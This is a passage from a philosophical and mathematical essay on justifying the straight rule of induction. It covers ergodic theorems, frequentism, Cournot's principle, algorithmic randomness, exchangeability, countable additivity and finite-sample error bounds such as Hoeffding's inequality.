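For the other direction, the limits of the averaged probabilities define a stationary process, called the stationary mean. An invariant event has the same probability at every place, so averaging leaves its probability in the stationary mean the same as in the original process. The event that the frequency of A converges is invariant. By Birkhoff's theorem it has probability one in the stationary mean, so it has probability one in the original process.

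The doubling blocks fail the condition. So does a coin whose chance of heads switches between 0.9 and 0.1 in blocks of doubling length, because its average probability keeps swinging between about 0.63 and 0.37. A hospital that changes its surgeons a few times and then keeps the same team satisfies the condition, if nothing else changes. The limit depends only on the last team, and the earlier records only slow the straight rule's convergence to it.

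Timo and colleagues prove that changing the unit of counting preserves the property when each term of a process is replaced by a word of one or more symbols. Suppose that half the patients at a clinic are ill, independently of one another, and that each ill patient comes twice in a row and each healthy one once. The record of visits isn't stationary, because the first visit is by an ill patient with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4. The share of visits by ill patients still converges, so the straight rule's estimate approaches 2/3 if we count visits and 1/2 if we count patients.

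These theorems assume that the observations come at exactly the right moments. Petersen (1996), in *Ergodic theorems and the basis of science*, reports that averages of repeated measurements typically diverge with probability one if their timing has random errors. Von Neumann's kind of convergence is less vulnerable to such errors. The problem seems serious for a quantity that changes continuously, such as pressure, and much less so for patients or tosses counted in order.

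Gray and Kieffer's result also shows the least that any theorem must assume to defend the straight rule for every event. If limiting frequencies exist with probability one for every event, the process is asymptotically mean stationary, so no weaker assumption guarantees all the limits. Someone interested in one event needs only that event's frequency to converge.

### An assumption about the future

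Reichenbach rejected this kind of defence as a foundation. He used Bernoulli's theorem to give posits a weight, but the chain of posits always ends in a blind one. He therefore concluded that a general theory of induction "must be given without the use of probability considerations". He interpreted the probability that a frequency persists as a frequency in a lattice of sequences, which people can find only by counting.

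Even without the frequency reading, the ergodic theorem depends on an assumption about the future. Stationarity means that every pattern of results is as probable next year as it was last year. This is Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past, stated for probabilities instead of outcomes. Asymptotic mean stationarity is weaker but also concerns the whole future. Suppose a coin has been tossed n times. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair and stays fair. Another is that it is fair up to toss n and then produces blocks of 1s and 0s of doubling length. Both give the record the same probability, 1/2^n, so the record is not evidence for one over the other. But the frequency has a limit, with probability 1, only under the first hypothesis.

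Skyrms treats stationarity as a feature of a person's degrees of belief, so he doesn't have to establish it as a fact about nature. Spanos instead defends the assumption as testable. In his view, philosophers' accounts of counting rest on stipulations such as the uniformity of nature, whereas statisticians use explicit models and check their assumptions against the data. He traces this practice to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1922 that one may test a model's adequacy after choosing it.

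Such tests can be powerful. In 100 independent tosses, a fair coin changes sides about 49.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The two-state chain changes about 10 times. Observing only 10 changes would be strong evidence against independence, even if the frequency of 1s were exactly 1/2. The straight rule cannot detect this dependence because it uses only the frequency.

But a test can only use past results. It can show that a process has behaved as if it were stationary up to now, and the coin that goes wrong after toss n passes every such test. Spanos is right that models needn't assume independent trials with a constant chance. A statistician who sees a hospital's death rate fall by a tenth each year can model the fall, and will then forecast better than someone who pools all the years and applies the straight rule. But that forecast assumes the rate of decline will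 stay the same.

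## Why the one sequence we observe should follow the probabilities

Even when all their assumptions are true, the limit theorems establish convergence only with probability one, and a hospital has only one series of patients. If a fair coin landed heads forever, the straight rule would estimate the chance of heads as 1 after every toss, although it is 1/2.

Every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, because the chance that the first n tosses match any given sequence is 1/2^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Whichever sequence the coin produces, an event of probability zero has happened. So the zero probability of endless heads can't be the whole reason for not expecting it.

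### Reading "probability one" as a frequency

For a frequentist, every probability is a frequency. "The frequency of heads tends to 1/2 with probability one" must then mean that in a second-level sequence, whose members are infinite runs of tosses, the share of runs in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 is 1.

Even if the share of runs that follow the probabilities is 1, there can be exceptions. If runs number 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on do not follow the probabilities, the share of bad runs still tends to zero, and ours could be run number 1. A frequentist can add that a run is unlikely to be a bad one, but that is another probability, which needs a third-level sequence, and so on without end.

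The weak law of large numbers works better here, because it concerns finite runs, and a single sequence contains many of those. Reichenbach defined a class of "normal" sequences, in which selecting only every k-th term, or only the terms that follow a given pattern, leaves the frequencies unchanged. If we cut a normal sequence in which half the terms are heads into blocks of 10,000, the frequency of heads will differ from 1/2 by 0.05 or more in at most one block in a hundred. This is a fact about frequencies in one sequence, with no second level. But an observer who has seen one block can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions, or whether the sequence will stay normal.

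Reichenbach accepted the regress, which is why his chain of posits always ends in a blind posit. The regress is harmless if, like him, one wants only the best available bet. Anyone who wants a reason to expect the observed sequence to match the probabilities has to add a principle that connects the two.

### Making the probability the limiting frequency

Reichenbach connects the sequence to the probabilities most directly, by defining the probability of heads as the limiting frequency of heads. On this view, a coin that lands heads forever has a probability of heads of 1, so it isn't a fair coin. The straight rule estimates that probability correctly from the first toss.

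Van Fraassen (1977), in *Relative Frequencies*, says this definition "cannot be true". One of his reasons is the conflict with Kolmogorov's axioms described earlier. Another, which he credits to Rubin, is that two events can each have a limiting frequency while their combination has none. Suppose two nurses each work every other day, and the calendar is divided into blocks of 2, 2, 4, 8, 16 days and so on. In the odd-numbered blocks both nurses work on the even dates, and in the even-numbered blocks one of them switches to the odd dates. Each nurse works half of all days, but the share of days both work swings forever between about 1/3 and 1/6.

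Kolmogorov's axioms require that if two events have probabilities, so does their joint occurrence. Reichenbach, however, regarded it as an empirical question whether a given class of events has a probability at all. His view is consistent, but it means that a hospital may know how often each of two nurses works and still have no probability that both are there. Williamson and two co-authors (2023) extend frequentism to such cases by replacing the single number with the whole range of values to which the frequency keeps returning, in this example from 1/6 to 1/3.

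Van Fraassen's next example is a machine gun that fires point-sized bullets at a target forever, where the probability of hitting a region is proportional to its area. The set of points that the bullets actually hit has area zero and therefore probability zero, but every bullet lands in it. So no sequence of shots can have hit frequencies that match the probabilities of all regions at once. For any countable list of regions, though, the strong law implies that each region's hit frequency matches its probability with probability one. Countably many events of probability one also have probability one jointly, so at least one sequence must match the whole list. Van Fraassen also defended what he considered the heart of Reichenbach's position, that the claims of statistical theories in physics are only about actual frequencies.

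Limiting frequencies also depend on order. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, …, half the numbers are odd. Now rearrange the whole numbers as

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the frequency of odd numbers is 2/3. Nine odd numbers before each even one would make it 9/10. Any endless series of tosses with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails allows the same trick. Time gives tosses a natural order, but a hospital could list its patients by date of admission, by date of discharge or by address.

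A frequentist could object that building the new order requires knowing which numbers are odd. If the tosses are independent and someone fixes the new order before seeing any results, the frequency will still tend to 1/2 with probability one. This is true, but it relies on the strong law, and so on the kind of probability that the identity was meant to replace.

Nobody tosses a coin forever, so some frequentists define the probability as the limit the frequency would have if the tosses never ended. Hájek's *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* attacks this definition. One difficulty is that a fair coin could produce an endless sequence with any limit, or with none. The natural reason to say the limit *would* be 1/2 is that the chance is 1/2, but then the chance explains the frequency rather than being defined by it. Reichenbach's practical limits avoid imaginary sequences,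 but a practical limit over a finite stretch can be as unrepresentative as any other sample.

### Cournot's principle

Another way to connect probabilities to the one sequence we observe is to adopt Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. If someone singles out an event in advance and its probability is negligible, we should expect it not to happen. According to *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026), the principle goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and is the central principle in applications of probability, above all in statistical testing.

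Kolmogorov gave two principles for applying his axioms, one about frequencies in many repetitions and one about a single trial. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) notes that the second, Cournot's principle, arguably makes the first redundant. A million tosses of a fair coin can count as a single trial. By the variance bound, the probability that the frequency of heads differs from 1/2 by 0.05 or more is at most 0.0001. If we name this event beforehand and apply Cournot's principle, we should expect the frequency to be within 0.05 of 1/2. This avoids the regress because we don't have to imagine repeating the million tosses.

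The event has to be named in advance because every possible record of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, and one such record always occurs. It would be surprising to write down a pattern first and then see it. But someone could write down all 2^100 patterns, so the combined probability of everything on the list also has to be negligible.

The principle doesn't follow from the axioms, which put no limits on what happens. Defending it on the grounds that improbable events named in advance have rarely happened would be an induction from a frequency. It is probably best to treat the principle as a further assumption about how to use probabilities. It also needs a probability model to start from. The 2026 paper suggests a variant, which it calls very speculative, that replaces the model's probabilities with a universal weighting and so needs no particular model. For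 any computable process, this weighting gives each outcome at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the process gives it.

Statisticians can use Cournot's principle to check a model as well as to make predictions from it. Spanos replies to the charge that frequentism is circular by pointing out that the strong law of large numbers is pure mathematics and needs no interpretation of probability. But he relies on statistical tests to connect a model to the world, and these tests reject a model when the data have a feature that would be very improbable if the model were true. His reply therefore seems to depend on Cournot's principle, or something like it.

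The principle gives no clear answer when every explanation is improbable. In the earlier example of a bag with 999 fair coins and one with a 0.7 chance of heads, the probability that a fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.0018. Someone who had named this event in advance and then saw it happen might conclude that the coin isn't fair. But the probability of drawing the biased coin was only 0.001. Something unlikely has happened in either case, so a rule for dismissing small probabilities isn't enough to compare the two explanations.

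### Known chances and rational belief

The American philosopher David Lewis connected chances to beliefs instead of events. His Principal Principle (1980) is that someone who knows an event's chance, and has no inside information about how it turned out, should believe in the event to that degree. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, write it as

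Cr(A | ch(A) = x) = x,

where Cr is a person's degree of belief and ch is the chance. They add Skyrms's condition that the belief should not change when the person learns other admissible facts. For independent tosses of a fair coin, the earlier results are admissible, and a film of the next toss isn't.

The chance that the frequency of heads fails to tend to 1/2 is zero, so a person who knows that the tosses are fair and independent should be certain that it will tend to 1/2. This is a requirement on her beliefs, and an endless run of heads would not break any law.

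Lewis's principle applies to people who already know the chance, while users of the straight rule are trying to find it out. But any inference from observed frequencies to chances also relies on the principle. In the bag of coins example, 65 heads count in favour of the biased coin only if a person's expectations for each coin match that coin's chances, as the principle requires. She also needs starting probabilities, which the principle doesn't supply.

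Barrett and Chen point out that the probability axioms alone don't imply the Principal Principle, so a person could reject it and remain coherent. Using the limit theorems to justify it would be circular. The theorems show that someone whose beliefs follow the chances has chance one of being right about long-run frequencies. But to conclude that she should be certain of being right, she has to assume that whatever has chance one deserves full belief, which is an instance of the Principal Principle.

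### Sequences that pass every test

Perhaps we can say exactly which sequences are the exceptions. We can't define a typical sequence as one that belongs to no set of probability zero, because every sequence belongs to such a set, for instance the set that contains only that sequence (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild 2026, *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*).

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf solved this problem in 1966 by considering only the exceptions that a computer program can describe. A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets U_1, U_2, U_3, …, where U_n has probability at most 1/2^n. A single program must list, for every n, the finite beginnings that put a sequence into U_n. A sequence fails the test if it is in all of the sets, and is random if it passes every test. For a fair coin, for example, U_n could contain the sequences that start with n heads. This set has probability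 1/2^n, and only the infinite sequence of all heads fails the test.

A similar test catches sequences with the wrong frequency. The proof of the strong law gave a bound on the probability that the frequency of heads at toss k² misses 1/2 by 0.1 or more. Adding these bounds from k = K onwards gives less than 25/(K − 1). So we can define:

- U_1 as the sequences with such a miss at some square number from 51² onwards (probability below 1/2)
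- U_2 as those with a miss at some square from 101² onwards (below 1/4)
- U_3 as those with a miss at some square from 201² onwards (below 1/8)

and so on. A sequence that keeps missing at the squares forever is in all of these sets and fails. The frequency hardly moves between one large square and the next, so a sequence that keeps missing 1/2 by 0.11 at any tosses also fails. The same construction works for every smaller margin. The frequency of heads in a Martin-Löf random sequence must therefore tend to exactly 1/2, with no exceptions.

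Almost all sequences are random in this sense. There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many tests, and the set of sequences that fail any given test has probability zero. The set of sequences that fail at least one test therefore also has probability zero.

This definition also handles reordering. If a program rearranges the tosses by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the results, a random sequence stays random and its limit remains 1/2. Someone who knows the results can still put two heads before each tail. Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar trick in physics, where an experimenter who knows the particles' exact positions sets the instruments so that every result comes out the same. Their guarantee covers only experiments that a program could specify.

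Randomness is always relative to an assumed probability measure, as *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) stresses. In a sequence that is random for a fair coin, the frequency of heads has the limit 1/2, while in one that is random for a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads, the limit is 0.9. Nobody can display a complete random sequence, because a program that printed it would also provide a test that the sequence fails.

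This leaves the question of why our sequence should be random. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, propose that a law of nature could require it to be. The usual law for a fair coin gives endless heads a chance of zero but still allows them, whereas their "constraining" law makes them physically impossible. In the 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum mechanics in which the particles' starting positions determine every result. David Albert had suggested imagining that God placed the particles by some "genuinely *probabilistic* procedure", but then the probabilities in that procedure need explaining. The constraining law makes such a procedure unnecessary because it allows only random starting positions.

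The law is precise, but like stationarity, it assumes something about the whole future. It also rules out no finite record, because every finite string of heads and tails is the beginning of some random sequence. Even 10,000 heads in a row would not violate it.

### Beliefs that ignore order

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that chances don't exist, and started from a person's degrees of belief. He called such beliefs exchangeable if the probability of a series of results depends only on how many of each kind it contains, not on their order. The table gives three exchangeable opinions about two coin tosses.

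| Opinion | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All chances of heads are equally likely | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Two tickets, one H and one T, drawn without replacement | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

De Finetti proved that anyone whose beliefs about an endless series of tosses are exchangeable has the same beliefs about the tosses as someone who thinks they come from a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads. These beliefs also determine how probable the second person must consider each possible chance.

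If the order of N tosses makes no difference to her, every arrangement of a given number M of heads is equally probable, so the first few tosses are like tickets drawn without replacement from an urn of N tickets, M of them marked H. When N is large, replacing the tickets would barely change the probabilities. Two draws give HH with probability 0.222 when 5 of 10 tickets are marked H, and 0.24975 when 500 of 1,000 are. With replacement, the probability would be 0.25 in both cases, as for a fair coin. Her beliefs about the first few tosses are therefore close to a mixture of coins with chances M/N, and the match becomes exact as N grows without limit. The two tickets in the table don't fit any mixture of coins, because every coin gives HH or TT some probability. The theorem doesn't cover them, since the series ends after two draws.

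Skyrms points out that someone with exchangeable beliefs must be certain that a limiting frequency exists and that experience will lead her to it. Reichenbach had left open whether the limit exists.

Barrett and Chen use de Finetti's theorem to derive the Principal Principle without circularity. If a person's beliefs are exchangeable, they correspond to a mixture of coins with different chances. Suppose she also accepts the constraining law for a fair coin. A coin with chance 0.6 would almost certainly produce a limiting frequency of 0.6, which the law makes impossible, so she has to give such coins no weight. Only the coin with chance 1/2 remains, so her degree of belief in heads on the next toss must be 1/2, whatever she has seen so far. With the ordinary law, she would first have to assume that she can disregard events with chance zero.

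The proof uses only one consequence of the law, the value of the limiting frequency, so it also works on Reichenbach's frequency reading. If someone is certain that an outcome's limiting frequency is 0.03 and her beliefs are exchangeable, she must assign probability 0.03 to that outcome in the next case. This connects frequencies to single cases, which Reichenbach's own argument didn't do. But the proof assumes exchangeability, which Barrett and Chen acknowledge expresses a commitment to induction. Someone who has seen the alternating sequence up to a 0 and expects a 1 next doesn't have exchangeable beliefs.

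Skyrms's more general result requires only that an agent's beliefs be stationary. By Birkhoff's theorem, the agent must then be certain that every event has a limiting frequency.

But the limit need not equal her present probability. Someone who considers all chances of heads equally likely gives heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2. She is sure that the frequency will converge, but gives only a 2% probability to a limit within 0.01 of 1/2. Her present probability is the average of the possible limits, weighted by how probable she considers each. She can be sure that the limit equals her present probability only if her beliefs are ergodic, as they are if she is certain that the coin is fair. In that case she would learn nothing about the limit from applying the straight rule, even after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. To learn from frequencies, she needs beliefs that are stationary but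 not ergodic.

Skyrms concludes that inductive scepticism comes in grades, depending on what the sceptic accepts. A sceptic who accepts chances and rules out no range of them expects to learn the true chance. A sceptic who doubts that chances exist, but whose beliefs are exchangeable, is in practically the same position. If his beliefs are only stationary, he must still expect relative frequencies to have limits. A more radical sceptic may doubt that people learn by updating on definite evidence. But if he regards his future changes of mind as learning, coherence requires his present probability to be the average of those he expects to have later. He must then be certain that his opinions will converge, though not that they will converge to a frequency. None of these arguments works against a sceptic who accepts none of their assumptions.

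All of these results are about what a person must believe, given her other beliefs. A dogmatist who has ruled out his coin's true chance can never learn it, but he is still certain that he will. Skyrms accepts this, writing that "we may be skeptical about each other but not about ourselves". The results answer a sceptic who has stationary beliefs and still doubts that limits exist. But a sceptic can consistently have other beliefs, and Hume asked why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past.

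### Sequences with limits as the exceptions

Topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with nearness, offers a way to measure how large a set of sequences is without using probability. Two sequences are near each other if they agree for a long time before they differ. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite beginning can be extended to a longer finite one that no sequence in the set starts with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and comeagre if the set of sequences outside it is meagre. Mathematicians regard meagre sets as negligible.

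By this standard, the sequences with a limiting frequency are negligible. Any finite beginning can continue past toss 1,000 with enough 0s to bring the frequency below 0.1, and then with enough 1s to bring it above 0.9. The set of sequences whose frequency varies by at most 0.1 from toss 1,000 onwards contains none that start that way, so it is nowhere dense. The same is true for any other number in place of 1,000. Every sequence with a limit belongs to one of these countably many sets, so the sequences with a limit form a meagre set.

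The mathematicians Stefan Banach and Stanisław Mazur devised a game that illustrates the idea. Two players take turns adding as many terms as they like to a growing sequence, and the first player wins if the endless result has a limiting frequency. The second player can always prevent this by alternately lowering and raising the frequency. If the sequence so far has 5 ones in 10 terms, he can add 40 zeros to bring the frequency down to 0.1. If we ignore his opponent's next move, he can then add 400 ones to bring it up to 0.9. However many terms his opponent adds in between, he can add enough to move the frequency again. By a theorem about such games, the second player has a winning strategy exactly when the set his opponent is aiming for is meagre.

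Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, report a stronger result by Calude and Zamfirescu. The sequences whose frequency swings forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, are comeagre. For a fair coin, these sequences have probability zero. The two standards of size therefore give opposite answers about which sequences are typical.

The topological standard has the advantage that it doesn't depend on first choosing a probability measure. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) uses it to accuse Bayesians of pride, for which "orgulity" is an old word. Bayesians update their degrees of belief on evidence, and theorems imply that they must be certain their beliefs will converge to the truth. In one of Belot's examples, a person sees a binary sequence one term at a time and wants to know whether it encodes a rational number, which it does if it eventually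 repeats some pattern forever. Suppose she is open-minded, so that whatever she has seen, some further data could make her more than 50% confident that it does, and other data could make her less than 50% confident. An opponent in Banach and Mazur's game could then push her back and forth across 50% forever. The sequences that do this are comeagre, yet she has to give them probability zero.

Belot's point also applies to the limit theorems. When an observer with exchangeable beliefs is certain that the straight rule's estimates will converge, she gives probability zero to a comeagre set of sequences.

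Cisewski and colleagues reply that the topological standard defeats itself. If modesty means giving probability zero to every meagre set, a modest person has to be certain that the frequency will swing between 0 and 1 forever. No evidence could change her mind, not even a million tosses with the frequency steady at 0.5. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants probabilities to follow topology, but a weaker one to the more cautious conclusion that neither standard of size alone gives a reason to expect our sequence to be typical.

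In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger thinks the worry mostly disappears if we take convergence to be about learning from a large but finite number of observations. According to *Pride and Probability*, convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several classes of problems, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

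### Adding up infinitely many zeros

The charge of pride and the strong law both depend on countable additivity, the axiom under which countably many events of probability 0 cannot together have probability 1. *Beyond Finite Additivity* calls it indispensable for proving the "with probability one" theorems. The strong law can fail if we assume only that probabilities add up for finitely many mutually exclusive events.

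Suppose a coin is fair for the first n tosses and then lands heads forever. Suppose also that a person gives each event the limit of its probability as n grows, where that limit exists, and extends these probabilities consistently to all other events. Every pattern of the first k tosses then has probability 1/2^k, as for a fair coin. For every m, "heads on every toss from the mth on" has probability 0. But "heads on every toss from some point on" has probability 1, even though it is the union of these infinitely many events with probability 0. This person is therefore certain that the frequency of heads tends to 1 rather than 1/2.

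She assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes the coin is fair to anything that finitely many tosses can settle. The weak law still holds for her, since it concerns finite runs. Countable additivity therefore makes a difference to beliefs about limits, but not to a bet that pays out after a million tosses.

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, replies to Belot by dropping countable additivity as a condition of rationality. Rational people can then be less than certain that their opinions will converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, extend this reply. Gong and colleagues (2021) object that the "modest" beliefs proposed in these replies are deceptive, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

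Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, show what countable additivity contributes. They consider an observer who watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He gives some probability to each sequence on a countable list of lawful ones, such as those a computer program could generate, and some to there being no law. A sceptic of the kind they name after Hume may never become nearly certain that there is a law, however long the data fit one. A sceptic of the kind they name after Goodman may never become nearly certain which law it is, even granting that there is one. They prove that the observer avoids both kinds of scepticism if and only if his probabilities are countably additive. Without countable additivity, he can avoid either kind but not both.

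So the confidence that evidence will eventually reveal a law for all time depends on countable additivity, an axiom about infinite sums, and someone who doubts induction could reasonably doubt the axiom too. But Pomatto and Sandroni prove that even without countable additivity, coherence makes Bob confident about any bounded stretch of the future once he has seen enough of a pattern. Suppose he initially gives a probability of 1% to heads on every toss. His probability for t heads in a row can't rise as t grows, and it can't fall below 1%, so it has to level off. Once t is large enough, his probability for t + 1,000 heads in a row is almost the same as for t heads, so after seeing t heads he is almost certain that the next thousand tosses will also land heads.

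How many heads in a row it takes to convince someone that a coin will keep landing heads depends on the probability they first give to endless heads. If they give it 1% and a fair coin the other 99%, 20 heads in a row make them 99.99% sure that the next thousand tosses will also be heads. If they start with one chance in a billion for endless heads, they need 44 to be that sure.

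## How far the rule can be trusted after finitely many observations

A hospital that estimates a 3% death rate from 400 operations needs to know how far off that figure might be. If the operations are independent and all carry the same chance of death, then by the variance bound, the probability of an error of 0.05 or more is at most 100/n, where n is the number of operations. This bound falls to 5% at 2,000 operations.

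Wassily Hoeffding proved a much better bound in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for any bounded quantities. For trials that give 0 or 1 it becomes

P(|h_n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The proof uses the quantity e^(θD), where D is the number of 1s minus the expected number np, and θ is any positive number. Since e^(θD) is at least e^(θnε) whenever D is at least nε, the probability that D is at least nε is at most the average of e^(θD) divided by e^(θnε). The trials are independent, so this average is a product of n one-trial averages, and Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most e^(θ²/8), whatever p is. The resulting bound, exp(nθ²/8 − θnε), is smallest at θ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Shortfalls obey the same bound, which accounts for the factor of 2 in front of the exponential.

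Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). So 738 trials are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, and 18,445 for an error of at most 0.01. A margin five times narrower takes 25 times as much data. Higher confidence requires a smaller increase, since about twice as many trials, 1,521 instead of 738, reduce the bound on the probability of an error above 0.05 from 5% to 0.1%.

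For 400 operations the bound gives a margin of 0.068, so the hospital could only say that the chance of death is probably below 10%. The margin is this wide because it has to hold for every p, including 1/2, where frequencies vary most. Edwin Wilson's 1927 method gives a narrower range, made up of the values of p for which the observed frequency is within 1.96 standard deviations of p. For 12 deaths in 400, this range is about 1.7% to 5.2%.

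The 95% means that the method gives an interval containing the true chance in about 95% of the cases where people use it. It isn't the probability that this hospital's chance lies between 1.7% and 5.2%. That probability depends on how common hospitals with various death rates are, just as the inference from 65 heads depended on how many biased coins were in the bag.

### Observations that depend on one another

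In the two-state chain that stays where it is with probability 0.9, successive terms carry much less information than independent ones. The same chain can be generated by repeating the last term with probability 0.8 and otherwise tossing a fair coin for a new one, since the next term then equals the last with probability 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. A record of 900 terms therefore contains only about 180 fresh tosses. Some of these determine a single term and others twenty, so the observed frequency weights them unequally and is only about as accurate as the frequency in 100 independent tosses.

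The exact figure comes from a formula in *Classical and Almost Sure Local Limit Theorems* (2022). For a long record, the variance of the frequency is approximately

(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is 1 minus the two switching probabilities. Here γ is 0.8, which gives the factor of nine already derived for this chain. The straight rule's standard error after 900 terms is therefore about 0.05, the same as after 100 tosses of a fair coin.

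Dependence weakens Hoeffding's bound in the same way. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a proof of a theorem in which the exponent is multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), where λ measures how slowly the influence of the chain's past states fades. For the two-state chain λ is 0.8, so the exponent is a ninth of what it is for independent observations. No larger factor holds in general, because the two-state chain comes arbitrarily close to the bound for small margins.

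| Margin, with 95% probability | Independent trials, variance bound | Independent trials, Hoeffding | Two-state chain, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 738 | 6,640 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 18,445 | 166,000 |

Dependence can also make the estimate more accurate. If the chain switches with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, then γ = −0.8 and the factor is 1/9, so 100 terms give about the same accuracy as 900 independent ones. In the extreme case of a strictly alternating sequence, the error after n terms is never more than 1/(2n).

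Someone who doesn't know the switching probabilities can estimate them from the same record. Mizera, Pang and Yuan (2015), in *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)*, do this to estimate the share of time that a simulated gene network spends in some set of states. They simulate a first stretch, count the switches in and out of the set, use the counts to calculate how long the record should be, extend it, and repeat until it is long enough. For a margin of 0.05 and switching probabilities of 0.1, their formula gives 3,458 observations, against 385 for independent trials. These numbers are lower than Hoeffding's because they rely on the normal approximation.

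They also found that an initial sample of the wrong length can bias the result. In the two-state chain, the first ten terms are all the same with probability 0.39. When this happens, the straight rule estimates the probability of leaving that state as 0, and the formula gives a required sample size of zero. The procedure then stops with an estimate of 0 or 1 for a frequency whose true value is 1/2. So a count of past switches is a weak safeguard when switches are rare.

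### Why no sample size is always safe

Switches can be so rare that the record contains none. Suppose someone tosses a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, and after each toss there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody swaps it for a coin with a 0.4 chance, or swaps it back. If either coin is equally likely at the start, the process is ergodic, and the frequency of heads tends to 1/2. But in 98% of runs the first 18,445 tosses all come from the same coin. The straight rule then gives about 0.6 or 0.4, an error of about 0.1, which is ten times the margin that 18,445 independent trials would guarantee with 95% probability. No test on those tosses could reveal the problem, because they are independent until the first swap. Getting within 0.01 of the limit with 95% probability takes about 400 million tosses.

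For any sample size, the swaps can be made rare enough that the sample is too small, so no number of observations is enough for every ergodic process. Ulrich Krengel proved something stronger in 1978. For any ergodic process and any sequence of error margins that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is an event whose relative frequency converges more slowly than those margins (Ryzhikov, 2022, *Slow convergences of the ergodic averages*). In almost every run, the error keeps exceeding the margins, however far the run goes.

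Ryzhikov (2025), in *Slow convergence almost everywhere of ergodic averages*, explains how to build a sequence in which the observed frequency converges slowly to the long-run frequency. Take an event that occurs at half the places in a sequence, then change the sequence so that the event never occurs within certain stretches, each a billion places long, that together cover a tenth of it. The long-run frequency drops to 0.45. An observer who counts 10,000 places will almost always be entirely outside these stretches and see a frequency of about 0.5, or entirely inside one and see 0. Repeating this with rarer and much longer stretches slows the convergence at every scale. Ryzhikov notes that a sizeable error can last from the Nth observation to observation number N^(N^N), which for N = 10 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

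Whether an event whose frequency converges slowly occurs at a given place can depend on terms very far away. For tosses of a fair coin, Hoeffding's bound for "this toss is heads" still holds despite Krengel's theorem. The speed of convergence depends on the quantity being averaged as well as on the process. For processes in continuous time, Podvigin and Ryzhikov (2026), in *The full diapason of convergence rates of Birkhoff averages for ergodic flows*, show that choosing this quantity can produce speeds from the fastest possible, with an error proportional to 1/t after time t, down to arbitrarily slow. Ergodicity alone is therefore not enough to determine a safe sample size, which also requires an assumption about how fast dependence fades, such as an upper limit on λ.

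A weaker guarantee is possible without such an assumption. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) shows that in general there is no computable bound on how soon averages get close to their limit. But one can calculate a point by which they must have gone through a stable stretch of any chosen length, for instance from some n to 1,000n. Stable here means that the average squared change across runs is small. The observer can't tell whether the value during that stretch is the limit. With the swapped coins, the frequency may stay near 0.6 from the ten-thousandth toss to the hundred-thousandth and later drift to 0.5.

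This is close to Reichenbach's practical limit, and it suggests a defence of the straight rule in this case. Someone predicting the next thousand tosses should prefer 0.6 to 0.5, since the same coin will almost certainly still be in use. Although 0.6 is the wrong value for the limit, it is accurate for all the tosses the person will live to see.

### Comparing errors after ten cases

The bounds so far limit how far off the straight rule can be, but another rule might do better on the same data. A common way to compare rules is the mean squared error, the average over many runs of the squared distance between the estimate and the true chance p. For n independent trials, the straight rule's mean squared error is p(1 − p)/n.

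A rule that adds imaginary cases pulls its estimates towards 1/2, which makes them vary less but introduces a systematic error. For Laplace's rule the two parts add up to

(np(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²)/(n + 2)².

Carnap's family with two categories has the same form, with λ imaginary cases instead of two. If λ is √n, the numerator of the mean squared error becomes n(p(1 − p) + (1/2 − p)²), which equals n/4 for every p. This choice gives the minimax estimator, whose largest mean squared error over all values of p is as small as possible. For ten trials, the estimate is (m + 1.58)/13.16.

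| True chance p | Straight rule | Laplace's rule | Minimax estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0074 | 0.0144 |
| 0.05 | 0.00475 | 0.0089 | 0.0144 |
| 0.2 | 0.0160 | 0.0136 | 0.0144 |
| 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0144 |

After ten observations, Laplace's rule has a smaller error than the straight rule when p lies between about 0.14 and 0.86, and the minimax estimator does when p lies between about 0.17 and 0.83. The straight rule is therefore a poor choice for a coin after ten tosses. For rare events, it has the smallest error of the three. After 400 operations with a true death rate of 3%, the minimax estimator's mean squared error is nearly eight times the straight rule's, while Laplace's is only about 7% larger.

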